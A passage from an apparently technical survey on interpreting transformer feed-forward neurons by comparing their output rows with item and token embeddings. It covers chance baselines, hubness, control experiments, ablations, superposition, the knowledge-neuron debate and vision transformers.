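If a category made up half the catalog, 59% of random rows would count as clustered. The table also shows that for a category with 40% of the items, requiring more than half instead of at least half cuts the chance level almost in two.

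The chance level of the clustered fraction for a whole catalog is the sum of the probabilities for its categories, minus the tiny probability that two categories tie at ten each. For a catalog with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is about 30%, most of it from the largest category. Raising the threshold to 15 of 20 reduces the probability to 0.002 for a category with 40% of the items and 0.021 for one with 50%.

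The chance level of mean purity is higher than the average share of any one category, because purity is calculated from whichever category turns out to be most common in each list. With ten equal categories, any given category supplies 2 of the 20 items on average, but the most common one supplies about 4.4, so the chance level is 0.22 rather than 0.10. With two equal categories, it is 0.59.

### Why real neighbors are not independent draws

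Similar items tend to have similar embeddings, so a row close to one watercolor set is probably close to others too. A random row that happens to point slightly toward paints will therefore have many paints among its nearest items.

The effect can be large even when the items in a category are only loosely similar. Suppose the 9,416 items form ten equal categories, with an average cosine of 0.2 between items in the same category and 0 between items in different ones. A random row's cosines with the items in one category then share a common part, which by chance is higher for some categories than for others. In the category where it is highest, it typically adds about 0.023 to every cosine.

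That advantage is small, but it has a large effect because so few items reach the top 20. The cutoff is a cosine of about 0.093, which 0.2% of the whole catalog exceeds, compared with about 1% of the category with the largest advantage, or roughly 9 of its 942 items. A typical random row therefore has a purity of about 0.45, twice the 0.22 for independent draws. A considerable share of random rows would count as clustered, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 for independent draws.

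The purity of random rows reflects what the model has learned about which items are alike, but that knowledge is in the item table, not in the rows. The purity of neurons therefore shows that they specialize in categories only if it exceeds that of random rows compared with the same item table.

### Items that are near everything

Nearest-neighbor lists also have a problem called hubness, in which a few vectors appear in a very large number of lists while most appear in few or none. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, trace it to the number of dimensions. They drew 10,000 random points, found each point's five nearest neighbors and counted how many lists each point was in. They measured the skewness of these counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts. With normally distributed points and straight-line distance,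 skewness rose from 0.1 in 3 dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

The hubs are points near the average of the data, which are somewhat closer to everything than other points are. This difference grows in high dimensions. Real data usually form groups, and the hubs tend to be near the center of a group. Across 50 real datasets, skewness correlated more strongly with the number of dimensions the data effectively use (rank correlation 0.80) than with the number of coordinates (0.62).

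Radovanović and colleagues found an exception in normally distributed points centered on zero, which produced no marked hubs when the distance was based on cosine. Something similar should apply here, although output rows and items are two separate sets of vectors. If the normalized rows average to nearly zero, no item has a general advantage, but if the rows share a direction, items that point the same way have an advantage in every list.

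In a layer with 4,864 neurons and lists of 20, each of the 9,416 Arts items appears in about 10 lists on average. If ten paints each appeared in 2,000 lists, mostly the same ones, those ten products alone would make nearly 2,000 neurons count as clustered. Counting how many lists each item appears in is a quick way to detect this, and it also helps to recompute purity without the items that appear in the most lists.

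Text tables have hubs too. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for them in five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they compared the vectors in the output table with each other, the main hubs were mostly junk tokens, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia and "madeupword0000" in OPT. OLMo was a partial exception, with little hubness once they normalized the vectors. A few junk tokens would have little effect on the median in the affinity formula, but eleven at the top of a row's list would determine it.

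Some hubs are useful, though. In the models' actual predictions, the hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, and the hubs that appeared more often tended to be more common in the text. On one dataset, Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not. Nielsen and colleagues therefore recommend correcting for hubs when comparing vectors for analysis, but not when studying predictions.

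Reading output rows falls between these two cases, because the rows contribute to predictions but are not predictions. In a recommender, a hub may be a bestseller that many neurons promote because customers often choose it. To decide whether removing the hubs is justified, it helps to check whether they are popular items and whether random rows have the same hubs.

### Item tables with few dimensions

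Shirkavand and colleagues save parameters in their Amazon models by building the item table as a product of two smaller matrices. The first has one row of $m$ numbers per item, and the second turns them into a full embedding. Every item embedding is therefore a combination of the same $m$ directions. Any part of an output row outside the span of those directions does not affect which items are nearest.

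With fewer dimensions, the nearest items are closer to the relevant part of the row and therefore also to each other. These are rough values for 9,416 items spread evenly over $m$ dimensions:

| Dimensions of the item table | Cosine of a typical near item with the relevant part of a random row | Cosine between two near items |
|---|---|---|
| 896 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

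The last column is the square of the one before it. With 8 dimensions, the 20 items nearest to a random row are very similar to each other, so they are likely to share a category if the table arranges items by category at all. Reducing the number of dimensions in the table can therefore raise purity without changing what the neurons do.

Affinity is even more sensitive, but only for trained rows. A random row in 896 dimensions has an item median of about 0.10 whether the table uses 64 dimensions or all of them. A row that lies entirely within the 64 dimensions but points in a random direction there has an item median of 0.37 and an affinity of about +0.25, although it favors no particular item. That affinity is ten times the size of the table-size bias and has the opposite sign. Such a row writes to the part of the residual stream that affects item scores. That may be a real preference for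 the item modality, but it is not evidence that the neuron stores knowledge about specific items.

### Controls, from cheapest to most expensive

Random vectors show how high the measures come out because of the tables alone. Geva and colleagues used ten random vectors as a baseline for their human readers, but a computer can process many more. With 10,000 vectors, the estimated chance level of the clustered fraction is accurate to about one percentage point.

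The random vectors should resemble the real rows in their overall statistics. Vectors with independent normal coordinates of mean zero reproduce the effects of table size, category size and similarity between items, but they produce few hubs and don't tend to lie in the item directions. Matching the mean and covariance of the real rows adds both effects. If the real rows still have higher purity than these matched vectors, something about the individual rows must explain it. Estimating a covariance takes many rows, which is a problem for small item experts. An expert with a quarter of the usual 4,864 neurons has only 1,216 rows for 896 dimensions.

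To make **randomly rotated rows**, the researcher multiplies every row by the same random rotation matrix. This preserves the lengths of the rows and the angles between them but breaks their connection to the tables. If 500 neurons have nearly the same output row, they all get nearly the same list, so either all of them count as clustered or none do. Separately drawn random vectors lack this similarity, which makes the layer's chance level look more stable than it is. Repeating the rotation 100 times gives a realistic range for the layer's average.

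A full rotation also moves the rows out of the item directions. If the item table is low-dimensional, a second version can rotate only the part of each row inside those directions. Each row then keeps its overall closeness to the item table, so any remaining difference in purity comes from which items the row points toward.

**Shuffling the category labels** reassigns them at random among the items but keeps every list of nearest items. The category sizes and any hubs stay the same. This control measures the effect of category sizes, and if there are no strong hubs, its results should roughly match the calculation for independent draws. It can't be used for affinity, which doesn't depend on categories.

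Shuffling labels is the weakest of the purity controls, because it destroys the similarity between items of the same category. Here are some invented results for a catalog with ten equal categories:

| Rows | Labels | Mean purity | Clustered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | True | 0.52 | 60% |
| Random | True | 0.45 | 45% |
| Trained | Shuffled | 0.22 | 0% |

The neurons look highly specialized compared with shuffled labels, but they score only 15 percentage points above random rows, out of a possible 55. A study that reported only the comparison with shuffled labels would attribute effects of the item table's arrangement to the neurons.

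**An untrained model** shows how much of a result comes from the architecture and the data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give the strongest warning against omitting this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They scored 100 features per autoencoder with a description test like the one Ye and colleagues used, except that the language model judged marked tokens instead of whole texts.

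In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The method had produced seemingly good descriptions of a network that had learned nothing. (Ye and colleagues also found high scores for a random model's neurons.)

When Heap and colleagues replaced the embeddings with fresh noise every time a token occurred, however, the descriptions did about as well as guessing. This suggests that the apparent structure came from the text. A repeated token gives a random network the same starting vector each time, and the network preserves some of that regularity. The features of the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those of the trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. This difference appeared in a measure of how many different tokens activate a feature, but not in the average score.

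In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher than the random one, and they cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They therefore do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Their study also concerns activations, whereas purity uses only weights. The parallel is still close, because random rows can reflect the structure of a catalog much as a random network can reflect the structure of text.

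The choice of random model also matters. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the model's initial weights did. Comparing only with the initial weights would have exaggerated the effect of training.

For purity, an untrained recommender is too weak a baseline, because its item table is also random and contains no groups of similar items. With a recommender built on a pretrained language model, a better baseline is the purity measured with the trained item table and the output rows from before recommendation training. Those rows have the structure learned from language but nothing learned from the catalog. In some of the runs by Shirkavand and colleagues, the original feed-forward layers stay frozen as the text expert, so the trained model already contains these rows. However, the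 item embeddings may have adapted to the frozen layers during training, in which case a high value would not be due to chance alone.

**Several training runs** with different random seeds are needed to claim that one design produces purer neurons than another, though this control takes the most compute. A layer's average purity looks very precise because the layer has thousands of neurons. If purity has a standard deviation of 0.15 across neurons, a difference of 0.01 between two layers of 4,864 neurons is more than three standard errors. But the neurons in a model all come from one training run and share one item table. If retraining with a new seed typically shifts mean purity by 0.02, a difference of 0.01 is not evidence that one design produces purer neurons. Adding more neurons or random vectors does not measure this variation between seeds.

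### What to report

A study that uses these measures should report:

- the length of the embeddings, the number of neurons per layer, and the number of items and text tokens after removing unused entries
- the number of dimensions of the item table, if it is a product of smaller matrices
- $k$, the purity threshold, and whether a purity exactly at the threshold counts
- the level of the category labels and the catalog shares of the largest categories
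- affinity with the full tables and with equal-sized random samples, each next to its value for random rows
- purity and the clustered fraction for random vectors, rotated rows and shuffled labels, with the method used to generate the vectors
- how many lists the most frequent items appear in, and the purity without them
- the results for the same layers before training on the catalog
- the number of training runs and the spread between them
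- the results for every layer, since with 24 layers and three measures, about four of the 72 comparisons would pass a 5% significance test by chance

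## Testing whether a neuron does what its output row suggests

An output row shows what a neuron would add to the residual stream if it were active, but not which inputs activate it or whether the addition changes any prediction. The key and the output row are separate weights, and training can pair them in any way that helps the model.

A small example shows how much a neuron's effect can differ from what its output row suggests. Suppose a recommender's vectors have three coordinates. The first is positive for text and negative for items, the second stands for knitting, and the third for painting. A ReLU neuron has the key $(1, 1, -1)$ and the output row $(-1, 1, 0)$.

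| Token | Vector | Coefficient | Cosine with the output row |
|---|---|---|---|
| "knit" (text) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| "paint" (text) | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 |
| yarn (item) | (−1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| watercolor set (item) | (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

With $k = 1$, the neuron's modality affinity is 1 − 0 = 1, a very strong preference for items. Yet no item activates it, and the only token that does is the word "knit". The neuron usefully turns this word into a recommendation for yarn, but its affinity doesn't mean that it processes items.

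This mismatch can't occur in an item expert, which receives only item tokens. A similar mismatch can still occur between categories, for example when a neuron responds to cameras but promotes tripods.

### When the neuron is active

The first test is to run the model on representative sequences and record every neuron's coefficient at every position. Let $A_{\text{items}}$ be the average absolute coefficient on item tokens and $A_{\text{text}}$ the average on text tokens. A simple index of selectivity is

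$$s = \frac{A_{\text{items}} - A_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{items}} + A_{\text{text}}},$$

which runs from −1 for a neuron active only on text to 1 for one active only on items. The toy neuron has an $s$ of −1 and an affinity of +1. Absolute values matter in gated layers, where positive and negative coefficients could otherwise cancel.

Together, the index and the affinity separate four kinds of neuron:

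| | Row closer to items | Row closer to text |
|---|---|---|
| **Active on items** | continues a purchase history | puts products into words |
| **Active on text** | turns a request into products | handles ordinary language |

For a finer measure, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, define token entropy. They add up a neuron's activation on each token $d$ of the vocabulary, divide by the total over all tokens to get a share $p_d$, and compute

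$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d.$$

Low entropy means that a few tokens account for most of the activation. The "neurons" in the original formula are coordinates of the residual stream, but the formula also works for feed-forward neurons if we compute separate entropies for positive and negative coefficients.

In the early layers of an ordinary 24-layer model, the entropy was about 9.4, which with natural logarithms corresponds to some 12,000 equally weighted tokens out of 32,000. In a model that keeps only the 64 largest of 1,024 coordinates at each position, it was between 6 and 7, or roughly 400 to 1,100 tokens. Much of that drop probably comes from keeping so few coordinates. A coordinate that responded equally to a random sixteenth of the vocabulary, the same fraction as 64 of 1,024, would have an entropy of only 7.6.

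The formula also gives common tokens more weight, because it uses total activation. A neuron that responds equally to every token would therefore look selective for the common ones. Dividing each token's total by the number of times it occurs fixes this.

Takahashi and colleagues propose a second measure, semantic entropy, to test whether the activating tokens are related in meaning. It takes the cosines between all pairs of those tokens, sorts them into bins and computes the entropy of the bins. But if a neuron responds to completely unrelated tokens, their cosines may all be near zero and fall into the same bin, which gives the best possible score. The average cosine is a safer measure.

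Strong activation by itself says little about selectivity. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express particular facts in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The table gives the average activation of the neurons they found and of neurons chosen only because they were highly active:

| Text | Knowledge neurons | Highly active neurons |
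|---|---|---|
| Mentions the subject and the answer (masked) | 0.49 | 2.47 |
| Mentions only the subject | 0.02 | 2.31 |
| Random | −0.02 | 2.24 |

The highly active neurons respond strongly to every input. One remedy is to standardize each neuron's coefficients. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) subtract the neuron's mean over 399 generic prompts and divide by its standard deviation.

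A neuron's output row may promote items unlike those that activate the neuron. In a memory for purchase histories, the row should promote the items customers tend to choose next. The test should therefore compare the items nearest the row with the items customers chose after the neuron's strongest activations. The control repeats this comparison with each row paired with a different neuron's activations.

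### How much the neuron adds

The second test measures a neuron's average contribution, the same product of coefficient size and row length used to weight the purity average. A low average can mean that the model hardly uses the neuron, however pure its list of nearest items is. It can also mean that the neuron is active rarely but strongly, as a neuron for looms might be in a shop that sells few of them. Recording the largest contribution as well as the average distinguishes the two cases.

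A large contribution doesn't prove that a neuron matters, either. *Darkness Visible* sorted 20 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small into three groups and set each group's coefficients to zero:

| Group | Neurons | Share of the layer's output | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |

The five core neurons promote very common words such as "the" and "in", which the residual stream already promotes, so removing these neurons changes little. However, the share column covers only the 11% of tokens on which a core neuron is strongly active, while the perplexity column covers all tokens. On the less predictable tokens, removing the core neurons raised perplexity by 2.4%.

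A neuron with a constant coefficient acts like a fixed bias, but its average contribution doesn't distinguish it from a neuron that responds to the input. Suppose two neurons have output rows of length 1. The first neuron's coefficient is always 5, while the second's is 10 on a tenth of tokens and 0 on the rest. Their average contributions are 5 and 1, but the standard deviations of their contributions are 0 and 3. The standard deviation better indicates which neuron carries information about the current customer.

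### Removing and amplifying neurons

The third test changes the neurons and measures what happens to the predictions. Suppose 50 neurons in the late layers have mostly paints among their nearest items. A reasonable experiment has these steps:

1. Choose the 50 neurons from their output rows alone, before looking at any predictions.
2. Run the model on new purchase histories with each of these coefficients fixed at its average. Setting them to zero would also remove any constant part that later layers rely on.
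3. Measure accuracy separately for histories that continue with a paint and for the rest.
4. Repeat with many random sets of 50 neurons from the same layers with similar contributions.

Matching the contributions is important because 50 random neurons may be mostly inactive, which would make them too easy a comparison. Here are some invented results, with 50 yarn neurons added:

| Neurons fixed at their average | Accuracy on paints | Accuracy on yarns |
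|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% |
| 50 paint neurons | 28% | 28% |
| 50 yarn neurons | 38% | 19% |
| 50 random neurons | 38% | 28% |

Removing the paint neurons lowers the score on paints by 12 points and on yarns by 2, while removing random neurons lowers each by 2. Removing the yarn neurons has the opposite pattern, so the larger drop on paints can't simply be because predictions about paints are more fragile. This pattern is called a double dissociation, a term from research on brain injuries.

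Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026), in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, report a double dissociation in a transformer trained on an artificial task in which the correct computation depends on the input. Separate groups of neurons handled sums and maxima, and the dissociation appeared when the groups were removed. This is good evidence that training can produce such modules, although the researchers call it definitive causal proof. Sums and maxima are distinct operations, whereas craft supplies overlap and the same customers buy many of them. The researchers also report neurons specialized for nouns and verbs in DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, which brings the result somewhat closer to ordinary use.

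Amplifying neurons is a weaker test than removing them. If a neuron's output row points toward words for paints, raising its coefficient will raise those words' scores almost by definition, at least in the last layer. The same applies to the polite words that Geva and colleagues promoted in GPT-2. Removing neurons on ordinary inputs tests whether the model uses them.

If removing the neurons has no effect, they may be unused, or other neurons may do the same job. Removing larger sets helps distinguish these explanations, as long as the random sets used for comparison grow too.

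Yona and colleagues used good controls in their search for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person or place, in Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 200 well-known entities, they chose the neuron with the strongest and most consistent standardized activation across prompts, then multiplied its coefficient by a negative number. With a factor of −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly specific for 131 of the 200 entities.

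In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the model an average entity vector at that position and activated one cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens this often:

| Activated cell | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| The right entity's | 63.3% |
| Another entity's | 1.8% |

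The wrong-cell control rules out that any strong disturbance would bring the answer back. The 63% is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned the activation strength for each entity and used only cells that had passed the first experiment. The first experiment doesn't show that the neuron is necessary, because a factor of −3 writes a large vector in the opposite direction, which may do more harm than removing the neuron would. The effects were weaker in the other six models.

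For 99% of the entities, the best cell was in the first six of 28 layers, where comparing output rows with the output table works poorly. A search for readable rows would probably have missed many of these neurons.

### Intervening on labeled units in recommenders

Two studies of sparse autoencoders in recommenders labeled units by the items that activate them and then changed the units. Neither recommender is a transformer, but the interventions illustrate the same problems.

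Arviv and colleagues started with the music recommender that multiplies user and item vectors. They raised the activation of one genre unit in Bob Dylan's vector, and he climbed into the top 30 recommendations for people who mostly listen to metal, contemporary pop and electronic music. Some success is almost guaranteed in an amplification test like this, because adding a direction shared by metal artists to Dylan's vector brings it closer to the vectors of metal fans.

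Their labels are also easier to get right than labels for feed-forward neurons. The autoencoder is tied, so it uses the same weights to read an embedding and to rebuild it. A unit that responds to metal artists therefore also writes in the direction of metal artists. A feed-forward neuron's key and output row are not tied in this way.

An autoencoder only approximates the vectors it rebuilds, and if the approximation is poor, intervening on it reveals little about the original vectors. Arviv and colleagues address this by also training the autoencoder to preserve the recommender's predicted scores. Without this objective, recommendations from the rebuilt vectors matched the original ones poorly. Feed-forward neurons avoid the problem because they are part of the model.

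*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* tested both directions on Amazon fashion products. Claude Opus 4.5 labeled the autoencoder's 50 units, and six of them appeared to respond to women's clothing. The researchers multiplied these six by 1.5 or by 0.5 and counted the products in the top 50 recommendations of 50 users:

| Condition | Women's products | Men's products |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53% | 31% |
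| Units multiplied by 1.5 | 54% | 30% |
| Units multiplied by 0.5 | 52% | 32% |

The changes go in the expected directions, and halving the units reduced bras and lingerie in particular. But the shift is small, since one percentage point is half a product per user. None of the three conditions scaled six other units, so it is unclear whether even this small shift is specific to the labels. Setting the units to zero would have been a stronger test than halving them.

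One of the six units had a consistent label, as its items were all women's clothing, but one of the lowest scores for similarity among the items' embeddings. A feed-forward neuron that responds to such items could serve the whole category even though no single output row is close to all of them.

### Why a category can be present when purity is low

A model can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature uses a combination of neurons and each neuron contributes to several features. This is called superposition.

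Suppose a layer has four neurons and the catalog has six categories, A to F, with embeddings in six separate directions. The layer activates two neurons for each category:

| Neuron | Categories that activate it | Output row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A + B + C |
| 2 | A, D, E | A + D + E |
| 3 | B, D, F | B + D + F |
| 4 | C, E, F | C + E + F |

For category A, neurons 1 and 2 are active, and their rows add up to 2A + B + C + D + E, so A ranks first. The same holds for the other five categories, so the layer gets every category right. Yet each row is equally close to three categories. If the 20 items nearest each row are split as evenly as possible among those three, every neuron has a purity of 0.35, and the clustered fraction at a threshold of 0.5 is zero. Low purity therefore doesn't show that a category is absent from the layer.

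The arrangement works only if few categories are active at once. If A and F are both active, all four neurons are on and all six categories tie. Superposition is useful for features that rarely occur together, as in many parts of a large catalog.

Superposition also complicates removal experiments. Removing neuron 1 leaves A, B and C each tied with two other categories, so the damage looks unspecific. Removing neurons 1 and 2 together eliminates A, weakens B, C, D and E, and leaves F intact. To find such a pair, a researcher can rank neurons by their contribution to the scores of one category, $m_i\,(\bar e_c \cdot v_i)$, where $\bar e_c$ is the category's average embedding minus the average over all items. This ranking doesn't require any row to be pure.

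Another option is to train a simple classifier to predict the next item's category from all of a layer's coefficients. This test needs a comparison with an untrained layer, since Ye and colleagues found that random neurons also do well on such tests. If the classifier succeeds, that shows the coefficients contain information about the category, but not that the model uses it.

Real models seem to contain features that no single neuron matches. Ye and colleagues found that most features a transcoder learns have no close counterpart among the neurons of the layer it imitates.

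### Concepts, neurons and later layers

We have reason to expect some concepts to line up with single neurons, because ReLU and Swish act on each neuron separately. This makes a single neuron a more natural unit than an arbitrary combination of neurons. The coordinates of the residual stream are not natural units in this sense, because rotating the stream along with all the weights that read or write it leaves the computation nearly unchanged.

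For *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models that differed only in their random seed and aligned two of them by their output tables. The directions the two models used for concepts in the earlier layers were still about 90° apart, as unrelated directions would be. A direction that represents "paint" in the middle of one model may therefore not resemble the "paint" direction in another model, or the embeddings of paints.

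Oskin also decoded the whole output of each feed-forward layer and measured its angle to the model's final scores. The angle was about 85° (cosine 0.09) through most of the model and about 55° (cosine 0.57) in the last layer. He argues that the middle layers avoid the output directions because attention averages vectors from different positions, which would blur any predictions those vectors already contained. Turning attention's vectors 10° toward the output directions did 64 times as much damage as turning them in a random direction. Without the averaging, the difference almost disappeared.

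These results concern the residual stream, so they are compatible with single neurons having clear functions.

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, measure how output rows affect neurons in later layers. To score how strongly an earlier neuron $s$ influences a later neuron $i$, they use

$$R_{s \to i} = (w_i \cdot v_s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat m_s).$$

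Here $w_i$ is the later neuron's input vector, $v_s$ is the earlier neuron's output row, and $\hat m_s$ is the earlier neuron's coefficient after normalization. The formula compares an output row with later neurons' input vectors instead of with embeddings. An early neuron whose output row has low purity might feed a late neuron whose output row clearly points toward paints.

They kept only the highest-scoring 5% of each neuron's inputs, replaced the others with their averages, and could still predict well whether the neuron would be active. In most layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the predictions ranked an active case above an inactive one over 90% of the time. When they kept a random 25% of inputs instead, the rate was between 70% and 86% in the middle layers.

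This is sparse compared with all possible connections, but far from one-to-one. A neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 133,000 earlier neurons and attention outputs as possible inputs, and 5% of those is still over 6,600. Far fewer are active on any one token, but tracing a category through the model would usually involve groups of neurons.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The longest-running argument about what individual neurons do concerns facts. Dai and colleagues used prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and measured how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the right answer. If $P(m)$ is that probability when the neuron's coefficient is $m$, and $\bar m$ is its normal coefficient, the contribution is

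$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar m \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar m)\,d\alpha.$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored highly on most rewordings of the same fact, about four per fact. Facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared almost none of these neurons. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for high activation changed the probability by less than 2% in either direction.

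The method selects neurons for nearly the same effect that the experiment measures, which weakens the 29% result as evidence. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral above equals $P(\bar m) - P(0)$, which is exactly the drop in probability when the neuron is set to zero. The doubling result and the activations on new web text are better evidence because neither follows from the formula.

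In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before plurals but doesn't require one. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together more than a rule of grammar. Removing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong form.

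"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" concludes that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, but some of its evidence fits the key-value view fairly well. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". A memory whose key responds to "Canada" would behave this way, because "Rome" doesn't activate it.

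Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, question whether successfully changing a fact by editing a component shows that the component stores it. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, restores the original state at one place in the model and measures how far the right answer recovers. If tracing locates a fact, editing the same layer should work best, but this was not the case for 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits succeeded in almost every layer tested, including those where tracing found little. The study covers whole layers, so it doesn't refute the claims about individual neurons, but it shows that an intervention that succeeds in one place may work equally well elsewhere.

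Later work has not settled the matter. *Darkness Visible* applied Dai and colleagues' method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 facts. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. These neurons don't store individual facts, but the result covers only one layer of a model quite different from BERT. The entity cells found by Yona and colleagues suggest the opposite, at least for popular entities in one model.

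*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) deleted the feed-forward layers and found that the ability lost was the recall of stored facts. It describes storage in these layers as a tendency, since attention weights store associations too. Different methods often identify different neurons as responsible. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked neurons by how informative their activations were and by the effect of removing them. The two rankings identified the same neuron as responsible in only one of five models.

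The objection that neurons merely follow co-occurrence is much weaker for a recommender, because the model is trained to predict which items the same people choose. The objection of Hase and colleagues still applies. If removing 50 paint neurons reduces accuracy on paints, the model uses those neurons for paints, but another 50 with unreadable output rows might matter just as much.

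## Models that take images or sound

An encoder computes the vectors for image patches and sound frames from the raw input, so there is no embedding table to compare output rows with. Hardly any two patches are identical, so nobody can list all possible patch vectors and find those nearest to an output row.

Some researchers have found a substitute for the missing table, while others have left the rows unread and labeled neurons by what activates them.

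### Substitutes for a vocabulary

| Reference vectors | Source | What a close match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Class embeddings | The output head of an image classifier | The neuron promotes that class |
| Averaged patch vectors | Pictures that the researcher runs through the model | The row resembles the model's representation of such pictures |
| Codebook entries | A network that sorts patches into a fixed set of codes | The row resembles a type of patch, if the model uses the codes |
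| Text vocabulary | The output head of a model that answers in words | The neuron promotes those words |

Using class embeddings is closest to the original method, because the classifier multiplies its final vector by them. They cover only the classes in the training labels.

Averaged patch vectors work for any model but depend on the choice of pictures. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, represent a picture after layer $\ell$ by the average of its $N$ patch vectors,

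$$\hat P_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{i,\ell},$$

and compare it with the same kind of average for a caption. Averaging again over a few hundred pictures of dogs would give one "dog" vector per layer. If most of the dogs are standing on grass, that vector will also contain grass. It will also contain whatever all pictures have in common, which one can remove by subtracting the average over all kinds of pictures.

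A codebook comes from a network such as VQ-GAN, which replaces each patch with the nearest of a fixed set of learned vectors. The codebook is a table of these vectors, but its entries have numbers instead of names. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, tried to have GPT-4o describe neurons from the code numbers of the patches that activated them, but GPT-4o would have needed more examples than fit into its input to learn what the numbers mean. A cosine between an output row and a codebook vector is also meaningless unless the model uses the codes as tokens, because the codebook and the residual stream are otherwise unrelated spaces.

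The text vocabulary is suited to interpreting neurons in models that take images or sound but output text. It shows which words a neuron promotes, but not which inputs activate it.

### Class embeddings in image classifiers

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) transferred the method to images most directly, in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They studied seven vision transformers, most of which choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Such a model usually adds one extra position, the class token, to the image patches. After the last block, it scores each class by taking the dot product of the class token's vector with that class's embedding.

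The researchers scaled all output rows and class embeddings to length 1 and computed every cosine between them. Category purity starts from a neuron and counts the categories around it. Their measure starts from a class $c$ and takes the highest cosine that any row in the layer reaches with the class embedding $e_c$:

$$s(c) = \max_i \cos(e_c, v_i).$$

This measure also has a chance level above zero. The smaller models have 3,072 neurons per layer and vectors of 768 numbers, so the best of 3,072 random rows would have a cosine of about 0.13 with any given class. Vilas and colleagues used models with random weights as a baseline, which accounts for this chance level but not for any direction that the trained rows share. In the deeper blocks of six of the seven models, the scores were significantly above the baseline and peaked higher in feed-forward layers than in attention layers.

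Here are the highest-scoring classes for four rows from layer 11 of two 12-block models:

| Model | Row | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 4 | racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball, croquet ball |
| ViT-B/32 | 33 | strawberry, pineapple, tray, banana |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 | boathouse, paddle, water buffalo, gondola |
| ViT-B/16 | 21 | guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster, catamaran |

The examples come from a manual inspection of layers with high scores, so they don't show how common such rows are. The boathouse row would also have low purity under most category systems, since its classes are a building, a tool, an animal and a boat, though all four are probably linked by water. Class embeddings do seem to encode typical surroundings. When the researchers removed all patches showing the labeled object from the input of ViT-B/32, the right class still ranked first for 39% of the remaining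 patches in the last block.

They also tested whether the models use these rows. At each position they took the five neurons with the largest coefficients and checked whether the correct class was among the top five classes of their rows. In the second-to-last feed-forward layers, the correct class appeared there more often when the model classified the image correctly than when it did not. In the same layers, the top class of the layer's whole output was also the top class of one of the most active neurons in 50% to 70% of cases. In the language model of Geva and colleagues, a layer's top token usually wasn't the top token of any of its rows. Single rows seem to matter more in an image classifier, at least in the late layers, though matches are also more likely with 1,000 classes than with a whole vocabulary.

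The effect peaks one layer before the end because only the class token is used after the last block, so whatever the last feed-forward layer writes at the patch positions is lost. The seventh model averages all the patches, so it doesn't lose this output. It was also the model that showed little sign of readable rows, and Vilas and colleagues suspect that it spreads each class over many rows.

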